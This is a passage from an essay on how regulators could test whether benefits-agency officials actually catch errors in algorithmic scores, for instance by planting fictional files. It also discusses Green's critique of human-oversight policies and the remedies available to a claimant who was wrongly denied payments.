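Airport security screeners already work with planted errors. According to the EDPS, software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. The main purpose is to keep screeners alert when real threats are rare, but the results also measure each screener's performance.

The benefits agency could invent claimants whose payslips contradict the recorded wages. It would make two versions of each file, one with a wrong score and one with the correct score, and give each official only one version. Suppose that over two years the official in the example sees 20 files of each kind, all of which should lead to continued payments. The official stops 14 payments after wrong scores and 4 after correct ones. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is then 71%, based on this official's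 own decisions rather than those of laboratory participants.

The lower bound is still an average over invented files, and the disputed file may have been harder or easier. With so few files, the results would also fit a lower bound anywhere from about 28% to 89%. They are better evidence about the agency's oversight arrangement. If 50 officials miss most of the planted errors, the agency can hardly say that its oversight works.

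At 15 minutes a file, 40 files take ten hours of each official's time, or €400. The agency must also make sure that no letter or payment goes out to an invented person. Officials who expect traps may start rejecting good scores, so the agency has to count those rejections too. If planted errors make officials more careful, as intended, the results will understate how badly the same officials performed before the tests began.

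### Paper compliance, false comfort and the unpaid claimant

Most agencies would probably prefer a checklist to an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance* describes a possible checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseer about over-trust and whether the system has a stop button. An agency could satisfy the first item by showing the overseer a few slides. The paper acknowledges the appeal of checklists, since experiments need specialists, their results may not carry over to other workplaces, and they may need repeating whenever the software or the staff changes. It suggests using an experiment where a checklist does not give a clear answer.

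That is a reasonable compromise for a small firm, but a large agency that decides thousands of cases a year can hide a few scores or plant a few files without much burden. It could still cheat by planting errors so obvious that every reviewer would catch them, so the regulator should choose the errors, preferably from faults that have occurred.

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they are fundamentally flawed, because they assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, which most research contradicts. He thinks such rules fail to help and also do harm, by making flawed software look safe and shifting the blame to junior staff. For example, after Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man over a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of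 the time.

Green also finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* judgment on sentencing scores. The court approved of the scores because they could improve sentencing, but upheld Loomis's sentence because the score had not changed it. If scores are never allowed to change a sentence, there is no reason to show them to judges. An agency contradicts itself in the same way if it buys software to improve its decisions and then defends each one by saying that the software made no difference.

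He would require an agency to justify the software before using it, with experiments showing that its staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve. The measurement described above answers part of his objection, since it produces the evidence he says is missing and could lead a regulator to withdraw software that officials cannot oversee. He also seems a little too pessimistic about people's abilities, since he cites child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

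But no measurement addresses his further point that good oversight can make an unjust system more respectable. If the agency shouldn't be scoring people by nationality at all, the system is unjust however many wrong scores its officials catch. Only a ban, or a decision not to buy the software, deals with that.

A fine goes to the state and better screens help future claimants, but regulators can also help the claimant who has already fallen behind on the rent. The other person's wages in the claimant's file are inaccurate personal data, and data protection authorities can order the agency to correct them. A regulator could also press the agency to reopen every file the mix-up affected, including those of people who never complained. The agency can decide these cases again without anyone having to prove why the first decision went wrong.

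Requirements that don't depend on proving causation will not compensate a claimant for months of arrears or an eviction. A claimant who wants that money still has to sue, and the provisional decisions, hidden scores and planted files would be some of the best evidence available in that lawsuit. This gives the agency a reason not to collect them, so a regulator who wants these records should make them compulsory.
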